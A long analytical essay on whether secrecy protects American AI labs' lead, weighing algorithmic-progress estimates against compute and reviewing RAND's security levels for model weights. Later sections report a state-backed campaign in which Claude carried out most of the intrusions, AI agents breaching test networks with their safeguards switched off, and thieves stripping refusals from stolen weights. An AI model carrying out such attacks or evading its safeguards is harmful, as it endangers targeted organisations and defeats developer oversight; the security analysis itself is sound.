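In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). American policymakers, Axios reported, had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimated that the lag had fallen to perhaps three to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

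Official testers found a wider gap in hacking, though they did not express it in months. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

### Two explanations of a short lag

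Most of these figures fall between four and eight months, short enough that both sides can cite them as support. Doubters such as Shlegeris take them as a sign that secrets matter little, and Interconnects credited Kimi K3 to a Chinese company doing well-known kinds of work at a larger scale.

Those who blame leaks can point to distillation. Mowshowitz called Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and judged it closer to the leaders in the later stages of training than in the first, which would make sense if the model had learned from other models' answers. Shlegeris conceded that because of distillation, the lag understates how far behind the followers' methods are.

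In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 on the index. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one eleventh as much training compute. If methods kept halving the compute needed every eight months, as they did historically, they would have cut it by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the index may overstate Kimi K2.5's ability. If neither is far off, the remaining factor of seven must come from Moonshot's own inventions, methods it copied, distillation, or faster progress across the whole field. The estimates don't show which, so either side can cite them.

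Every one of these measurements dates from a time when most channels were open, and Gan's equation for a follower's progress shows why that matters. Suppose that the leader makes one month's worth of progress each month and that the follower stays six months behind. The follower must then be moving at the same pace:

own research + δ × 6 = 1

If δ is 0.1, 60% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion and 40% from its own research. If δ is 0.02, the shares are 12% and 88%. Both followers are six months behind and would look the same on test scores. But if perfect secrecy stopped all diffusion, the first would fall behind by a further seven months every year and the second by about six weeks. If secrecy also slowed the leader by 10%, the first would still fall behind by a further six months a year, but the second by only about a week.

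OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a leader closes a channel. Shlegeris estimates that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, from November 2023 at the latest until September 2024, and no other company released a reasoning model first. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1 became public, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the technique in about two weeks. The secret seems to have held until OpenAI released the product, and to have lost most of its value soon afterwards. But rivals may already have been close to the idea, or may not have tried hard until they knew it worked.

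## Are secret methods worth more than computing power?

Aschenbrenner claims that a rival without a lab's secret methods could need a cluster of chips 10 to 100 times larger to make up for them. Researchers have tried to measure this trade-off between methods and compute, mostly to forecast AI progress, and their results allow a rough check on his claim.

### Converting months into compute

The common unit for methods and chips is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor f by which a new method cuts the compute bill. If the old method reaches a certain performance with compute C, then

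compute needed with the new method = C / f

A rival without the new method would need f times the compute to keep up.

The usual estimate is that the field's methods improve about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which fitted a statistical formula to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The total gain came to about 22,000-fold, or 2.83-fold a year, which is the halving every eight months that forecasters often quote. At a round threefold,

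worth of a secret lead of t years = 3^t

If no rival stole a leader's new methods or found them independently, the leader's advantage would be equivalent to having 10 times the compute after about 2.1 years, and 100 times after 4.2 years. Aschenbrenner's range therefore requires a lead of two to four years. A lead of seven months, the usual estimate of China's lag, would be equivalent to about 1.9 times the compute. The 2.5 months at which Shlegeris valued an insider's knowledge would be equivalent to about 1.3 times, which a company could match by using 30% more chips.

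Using a standard formula for how models improve with scale, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. By the same formula, even ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the errors, and 1.9 times the compute removes about 9%.

The threefold rate is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests and estimated about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess was tenfold for all stages of training together, and he thought the true figure was probably between 2 and 50. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually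 be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability might fall 60-fold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Worth of 2.5 months | Worth of 7 months | Time until worth 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 years |
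| The 2024 study, first stage of training | 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 | 2.3 | 11 | 7 months |

The 60-fold rate describes followers, who can use whatever has leaked or appeared in papers since the leader got there. It measures how quickly an achievement becomes easy to repeat, which is closer to the rate at which a lead loses its value. It therefore supports Aschenbrenner less strongly than it seems to, although it would make a seven-month lead worth a factor of 11. A commenter on the same post thought 60-fold was too high for catching up and threefold too low.

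The threefold figure is also in doubt. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, but some have better methods and data. If those developers also have the most compute, the formula can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, an objection that Ho called potentially devastating.

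Ho pointed out that efficiency gains of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a model almost six years older, though their designs are not very different. He suspected that much of the improvement came from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

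Producing good training data takes both know-how, which can be kept secret, and money. A spy can learn how a company filters web pages, but the company's rivals would still have to pay experts to write examples or run models to generate them. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data, according to Epoch AI, so that part of their advantage is more like owning chips than keeping a secret.

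The program nanochat, which trains a language model about as good as GPT-2 for $73, provides a small check on all these numbers. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the original seven years earlier, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guessed that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, fitting the software to the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. On that split, methods and software improved by about 1.4-fold a year, or 1.9-fold if data is included. Byrnes said he had never trained a language model, but the resulting rates are at the low end of the table, where a seven-month lead is worth very little.

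All these conversions assume that a rival could do without the method if it had enough compute, which may not be true. If the old method levels off before it reaches the new one's performance, no value of C is large enough, so the gain has no finite value and a rival can't replace the secret by buying more chips. Byrnes listed several changes that he did not think anyone could sensibly express as efficiency, including training on human feedback and the ability to handle images. Aschenbrenner's hoped-for way past the data wall would also be a gain of this kind.

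The best recent candidate is the change from ordinary models to reasoning models, and even its value can be estimated in compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated that it was worth about ten times the compute in the first stage of training, though reasoning models cost much more to run. At the ordinary rate of progress, threefold a year, a gain that this one idea provided would take about two years. Aschenbrenner's lower figure is therefore realistic for an exceptional secret, for as long as its owner can keep it.

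### Two published ideas

The 2024 study measured total algorithmic progress but did not identify which inventions produced it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to break that total down by invention, and its findings change what the threefold rate means.

The researchers first ran ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They tested changes to, among other things, how a model keeps track of word order and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Most of these improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold saving, but because the improvements overlap, a model with all of them needed only 7.9 times less compute than the pre-transformer baseline. Adding rough figures from other papers for data and a few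 untested methods brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

These models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The researchers argued that the missing gains appear only in larger models. The LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, was the standard design for language models before the transformer. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers estimated that the factor was about 77 at the scale of the largest models of 2017.

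A method whose gain grows like this is scale-dependent. The growth follows from the way errors fall as compute rises. Suppose that errors shrink in proportion to C^(−a) under the old method and C^(−b) under the new one, with b larger than a. Setting the two performances equal gives

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

If a were four-fifths of b, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 1.6, without anyone inventing anything further.

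The other scale-dependent change corrected an earlier recommendation. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. In 2022, DeepMind showed that the model and its training data should grow at the same rate. The mistake made little difference to small models, but it mattered more as models grew.

Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, the study attributed a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to the correction and 2.6 to everything else. Together they make about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be shares of the logarithm:

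(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 ≈ 88%

Two ideas account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain that the study could explain. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the correction five years later. The historical rate of progress therefore mainly reflects what developers got from public ideas as they bought more chips. It doesn't show how much methods developed in secret improve each year.

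Byrnes imagined that the field had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025, while models kept growing. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose tenfold over those years, the 2024 study's method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although the algorithms had not changed.

This also shows why the baseline matters. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of ever larger modern models with two older designs, the LSTM and an ordinary transformer. The modern models' efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stayed at twice that of the transformer. A rival today already has the transformer, so the value of a secret is its gain over the best method the rival already knows. But Aschenbrenner's calculation uses a rate that researchers measured against much older methods.

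The same findings partly support him. If Google had kept the transformer to itself, that single idea would have been worth 77 times the compute at 2017 scale, or about four years of progress at the threefold rate. Its value would have kept rising as Google built larger models. An equally important discovery kept secret today could be worth more than the table suggests.

It would also be worth most to a rival that already had a lot of compute. With very little compute, about 10^16 operations, the study estimated the total gain since 2012 at perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. A small company that stole a scale-dependent method would get only this small-scale gain, while a state with data centres close to the size of the leader's would get nearly the full gain.

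Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the study, called its extrapolation from small models heroic because the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. A slightly wrong slope in the LSTM results would change the total a great deal, although the two big changes still accounted for most of it when the researchers varied the difference in slope by 25% either way. Developers have spent years tuning transformers for large-scale training, but not LSTMs, so the comparison may be unfair to LSTMs. A factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 also remains unexplained, and could come from better data, many small tricks, or an error in one of the two totals. The experiments cover neither reasoning models nor anything invented after 2023.

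### What separates one company's models from another's

A more direct way to look for valuable secrets is to ask whether some companies get more out of the same compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted the equation

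log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The period term covers progress that all developers share, the company term is the same for all of one developer's models, and the remainder is specific to a single model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so any other effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/0.79). At equal compute, models from the latest period scored 0.69 higher than those from the earliest, so shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

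Companies differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft's term was 1.41, which means its models matched those of small developers while using about 61 times less compute. DeepSeek's term was 0.28, which means its models used only 2.3 times less. Companies that specialise in smaller models seemed to have the biggest advantages, though the evidence for this was weak.

At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The best model in the earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the latest was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while the remainder reduced the gain by 1.3. Mertens and colleagues concluded that no company or country is likely to keep the lead without access to more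 compute.

Efficiency mattered much more for models trained with little compute. The leading developers cut the compute needed to reach a low score on the test by a factor of 50, and shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to that reduction. This suggests that a company's own methods mostly help it match last year's performance with less compute.

This seems to count against Aschenbrenner's argument, but the study is weakest on the leading companies, which matter most to that argument. They don't disclose how much compute they use, so the figures for large closed models are one website's guesses. If GPT-4.5 used less compute than the website guessed, the equation overstates the effect of compute, and the fall in the remainder may be an artefact. The researchers repeated the analysis without those guesses and still found that compute dominated, but this meant leaving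 out many of the companies whose secrets are at issue.

The estimates for those companies are also too imprecise to be much use. Converted in the same way, OpenAI's term implies about a tenfold advantage over small developers and Anthropic's about ninefold, but for both companies the margin of error includes no advantage. If OpenAI's real advantage were tenfold and DeepSeek's 2.3-fold, OpenAI's know-how would be worth four or five times the compute in a contest between the two, but it would be worth nothing if OpenAI had no real advantage.

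Not all of that know-how is secret, either. The company term includes good engineering, proprietary data and help from "teacher" models, whose answers a developer uses to train smaller ones. Teacher models may explain much of Microsoft's high figure, since Epoch AI cites the company's Phi models as an example of how much a small model can gain from data written by other models. Efficiency also varied widely within companies, with a single developer's more efficient models getting about 41 times as much from their compute as its less efficient ones. If a company had a secret that improved all its models, they should vary less.

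The study left out reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. It therefore excluded the one recent method that may well be worth a tenfold increase in compute. When the researchers added ten reasoning models back in, frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute, but compute was still the most important factor.

The share of past progress that a factor explains also depends on how much the factor varied. Compute at the frontier rose 5,000-fold in these data, and no difference in methods could have had as large an effect. But two present-day rivals might differ by a factor of ten in compute and a factor of five in methods, in which case both would matter. The company term also cannot detect the value of a secret method once every company has it. If methods leaked as freely as Aschenbrenner believed, their value would appear as shared progress, and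 the companies that invented them would seem to have no advantage.

### The price of finding a method

Without stealing a secret method, a rival can either train with the older method, using f times as much compute, or search for the secret one independently. The secret is worth no more to the rival than whichever option takes less compute, so its value depends on how much compute the search takes.

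Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in the first stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Researchers with eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that large developers buy by the thousand, could have developed about half the methods. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the methods took almost no computation to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though testing them could require many chips at once.

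Barnett concluded from this that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods in rival countries. The finding also suggests that secrecy would do less to hold rivals back, since a rival that can discover methods with little computing power has less need to steal them. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for its model, although that count may be inflated because companies tend to cite their own work.

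But published experiments account for only part of the compute needed to develop a method. Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts, earlier work that a method built on, later tests at full scale, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. The compute behind a new method also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical method of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which is too many for most university groups but not for a large company or a state.

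Testing at scale may be the most expensive part. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided methods into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. From published results, they estimated that the transformer was worth a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute, and that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, were worth a 7- to 11-fold increase. Two methods that help at any scale were each worth less than a twofold increase.

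They then trained a small language model in two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Two of the methods from the large-scale group hurt the smaller model. One was sparse attention, which limits the model to using only some of the earlier words. Its gain was 0.52, meaning the model needed almost twice the compute. In the larger model its gain was 0.96, so it made almost no difference.

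A researcher with only the smaller model would have dropped sparse attention, much as the Germans dropped graphite. But the experiments stopped before the method became useful, so the claim that it helps at large scale depends on other papers. The methods also don't sort neatly by scale. Three from the any-scale group together saved a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts at only twofold at every scale.

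Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that "hardware and algorithms are complements", because large amounts of compute reveal methods that nobody could have recognised in small tests. He attributed perhaps 99% of the historical gain to methods that depend on scale. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might improve itself, had argued that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that discoveries have not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest training runs. Josephson thought this a fair point, but replied that even a small experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s.

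Barnett and Josephson can both be right. Coming up with an idea may take eight chips, while finding out which idea is worth risking a large training run on may take thousands. A leak from a leading company would then be valuable mainly because it confirms that an idea works. The idea itself may already be in a paper that many people have read and set aside.

Company accounts give a rough idea of what it costs to search for better methods. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, data generation and unreleased models. A rival that knew exactly what OpenAI had learned could in principle skip much of this spending. Skipping all of it would cut the total about tenfold,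 which again matches Aschenbrenner's lower figure, but any real rival would still have to generate its own data and get the methods to work on its own machines.

If Chinese followers were getting methods from the leaders without doing the research themselves, they should be spending most of their research compute on final training runs. The share spent on those runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI. MiniMax's higher share could mean that it learns a lot from the leaders, but it falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu thought that three companies were too few to settle the question.

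A rival short of chips might try to find secret methods by using more researchers, but nobody knows how well this works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on whether researchers can replace experiments and found only one attempt to measure it, with inconclusive results. If people can replace chips, China's large supply of engineers will gradually rediscover any American secret. If each researcher needs a certain number of chips to be useful, export controls also protect secrets by slowing the rival's search for them.

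### A secret's value depends on who else has chips

The effects of better methods and more computing power multiply, so which matters more depends on the rival. If two companies have the same number of chips, methods determine which is ahead, and even a 1.9-fold advantage is enough. Against a rival with a tenth of the chips, the same advantage is a minor addition to an existing lead.

Scale-dependent methods tilt the balance further. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and a secret method worth a factor of 8 at its own scale. The leader's advantage in effective compute is

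10 × 8 = 80

Now the method leaks. At the follower's smaller scale it is worth only a factor of 5, so the advantage falls to

(10 × 8) / (1 × 5) = 16

The leak has erased most of the leader's advantage, but the leader is still further ahead than its tenfold lead in chips alone would put it. If the follower had owned as much compute as the leader, the same leak would have erased an eightfold advantage entirely.

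By 2026 estimates, compute makes up the larger part of the American lead over most Chinese developers. According to figures collected by Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about 14 times as much on research compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A seven-month lead in methods would be equivalent to having 1.9 times as much compute at the usual rate of progress, or 3.8 times as much at Ho's tenfold rate. To match the advantage in chips, the American lead in methods would have to be at least a year at Ho's rate and more than two years at the usual rate. Aschenbrenner's ranking fits the situation he expected, in which China builds as many data centres as the United States.

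Export controls therefore partly substitute for secrecy, because a rival short of chips can do less with a stolen method and may fail to recognise good methods by itself. Secrecy helps a leader more when its rivals have plenty of chips. Patel and Han argued that improvements in model design had mattered less for saving compute than for making very large amounts of it usable, because big training runs are prone to become unstable or run out of memory. This also suggests that secrecy matters less against rivals with few chips, since a company with 1,000 chips has no use for a method of keeping 100,000 working on one model.

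*Two AI Metrics Diverged* shows that whether a lead in compute would last if every method became public depends on what people want from a model. If performance is measured on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, a follower with a fixed budget eventually catches up, because hardware and methods keep improving for everyone and the leader cannot score above the maximum. The leader can stay ahead on a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete, for as long as its spending grows faster than the follower's. A government may therefore find that neither chips nor secrets keep a particular dangerous skill scarce for long, while a company that competes to do ever longer projects could benefit from both indefinitely.

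The distinction between chips and methods may be fading. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as a sign of how quickly AI is entering research. A company with more compute can run more copies of a capable model and test more ideas, so its lead in compute produces new secrets. A rival that stole its methods would have to keep stealing, because it would lack the machines used to find new ones.

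## Stolen weights: the route that secrecy can best close

Weights are easier to guard than methods and quicker for a thief to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what protecting weights would take, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its five security levels are now a common way to describe how safe a model is from theft. On that scale, the leading companies in 2026 could keep out most criminals but not a capable state.

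### A file that nobody needs to know

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, far more than anyone could memorise, and RAND expected them to grow. Hardly anyone has to read them, because people who use or study a model mostly need its answers, which a program can supply without exposing the file.

A company can therefore keep its copies on a few servers, log every access and raise an alarm when a lot of data starts to leave. It can also install hardware that caps how fast data leaves the building:

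time to copy = size of file / permitted rate of output

If transfers are capped at one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file (Dean's figure for a leading model) takes 23 days to copy. A one-kilobyte note describing a method takes a thousandth of a second, so the cap is useless for protecting methods.

Practice has been looser than this. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI after the RAND study came out, weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops. The speaker expected companies to move them into data centres.

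### What the thief gets

GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who steals a model's weights avoids that expense and pays only the cost of running the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also has to know the model's design, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the file. The developer can't monitor how the thief uses the stolen model or refuse dangerous requests.

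Even at half a cent a time, running the model becomes expensive if the thief wants to serve a whole economy or run thousands of copies, so a state short of chips would get less out of the theft. The stolen file also has none of the leader's later improvements. Suppose a rival's own models are seven months behind the leader's, both sides advance at the same pace, and the rival steals the leader's newest model. The rival catches up at first, but after seven months the stolen copy is no better than what the rival would have built anyway. To stay level, the rival would have to steal every new model.

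That calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the stolen weights. This is too strict, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The calculation is also wrong if the stolen model can do AI research by itself, the case that worried Aschenbrenner.

### Five levels for five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each class with a security level. The table lists the limits of each class, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later reused for methods.

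| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services' standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
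| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

Insiders don't fit neatly on the scale. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money than a criminal gang but already has access. RAND grouped the two because stopping either takes about the same investment.

The same state can run operations in both of the top two classes. The most capable countries can run more than 100 operations a year in the fourth class, but reserve the fifth for a handful of targets. The protection a company needs therefore depends on how badly a foreign government wants its model, which the company can't know.

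Repeated attempts also matter, because RAND's ratings describe the chance that one operation succeeds. The arithmetic is the same as for spies among a company's staff: if a state made 20 independent attempts with a 2% chance each, the chance that at least one worked would be about 33%. (In practice, a company that catches one attempt may learn how to stop the next.)

RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four of the categories are fairly ordinary hacking:

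- running malicious code
- stealing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- getting around that system, for instance through a forgotten copy of the file

The others cover weaknesses specific to AI software, eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and employees who are bribed, blackmailed or planted. Attackers have used nearly all of these. Since each can give separate access to the weights, a company can't make up for poor vetting of staff with excellent software. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for states, so a company that has prepared for criminals may not have considered them.

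The defences become stricter at each level. At level 1 the company mostly has to use modern software and reputable cloud providers properly. At level 2 it keeps weights only on servers and records every sensitive interaction with them. At level 3 it has to assume that an attacker is already inside, so it cuts the number of people with access and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. At level 4 hardware has to enforce the most important rules instead of software. This hardware includes chips that support confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs.

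### The highest level

At level 5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Everyone who enters is supervised. Software and hardware come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. An attacker has to get through eight independent layers of security, compared with two at level 3. Engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to fix a fault, even if customers lose service. RAND wanted protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held top-secret information.

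RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment did not exist yet, and parts of the work could take years. RAND also expected companies to need help from national security agencies. Leading states hold large stocks of software flaws that nobody else has found, and may be years ahead of public knowledge in other techniques. A company's security team can hardly design defences against methods it doesn't know about, but an agency that uses similar methods might know what to look for.

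In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who had led the 2024 study, called for a national effort to make that level achievable. The proposal, published by the American think tank IFP, would have the White House coordinate the intelligence agencies and several departments, including Defense and Energy, over two to three years. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for data centres at this level. They tried to write it so that researchers could still work productively.

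It is uncertain whether level 5 would be enough. The experts whom RAND consulted mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought that level 3 would already keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also said that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. If the pessimists are right, a developer can make theft slow and expensive but can't rule it out.

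### Where the companies stood in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary by Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at level 3 and that stopping China would take much more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do a lot more and that the government should make them.

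The company objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, since outsiders can't see many of the measures on RAND's list. But according to Faisal, Anthropic had conceded in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of undiscovered software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other leading developer met the standard either, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

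Known thefts of leading models are rare. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. It cited a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a model whose leak the French company Mistral confirmed in early 2024. These leaks are known because the models became public. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew about by leading states had never become public. The few known cases are therefore weak evidence that no other models have been stolen.

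A break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 shows what separating the weights can achieve and what it leaves exposed. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to attack Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents got into its business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). By Cathedral's account, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

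Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. If so, the episode is a poor test of how well Anthropic protects its weights, because an intruder who wanted them would have tried to go further. It suggests that a weakness in ordinary office software doesn't necessarily expose the weights if the company keeps them elsewhere.

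### Serving customers

Weights are safest in storage with no outside connections, but a developer can't sell access to a model kept that way. Customers expect answers over the internet at any hour, so working copies have to sit on machines that the internet can reach, at least indirectly. This is why RAND made an exception for these copies even at level 5, and recommended developing devices that would let a model answer questions without letting its weights out. Some customers also want to run the model on their own premises, where another organisation's guards and staff have to protect it.

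Running more copies of a model also weakens the cap on outgoing data. Suppose one copy of a two-terabyte model serves 1,000 people at once and sends each of them 200 bytes of text a second, about 30 words. A cap below 200 kilobytes a second would slow the service. At that rate the whole file would take nearly four months to leave, and customers would notice long before then if stolen data replaced their answers. But a popular model might need 100 such copies in several data centres, and their combined output could carry the file out in about 28 hours, so the company would have to monitor all of them together. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps: some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive.

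A company could avoid much of this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up the income that pays for the next one.

### Cheaper attacks

RAND's scale measures attackers partly by how many skilled people they have, and AI models can now do some of those people's work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*, the model carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the operation, and the hackers stepped in only occasionally.

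Models improved quickly after that. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ones, including Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

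RAND's second class of attacker has $10,000 and several weeks to spend on an attack. If a model can replace experienced hackers, a small group may mount an attack that used to need a criminal gang, and a company at level 3 could become more vulnerable even if its defenses stay the same. Nevo expected AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources in this way.

The test doesn't show that such a group could steal weights from OpenAI. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the simulated network, whereas constant monitoring is a large part of level 3. A model on a rented server also can't bribe an engineer or get past a hardware cap on outgoing data. The leading companies can even benefit from such models, since they have the strongest ones first and can use them to search their own networks for weaknesses.

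The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would have had a harder time using them to hack. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's monitoring and might be able to remove its built-in refusals. Stealing one strong hacking model could therefore make the next theft easier.

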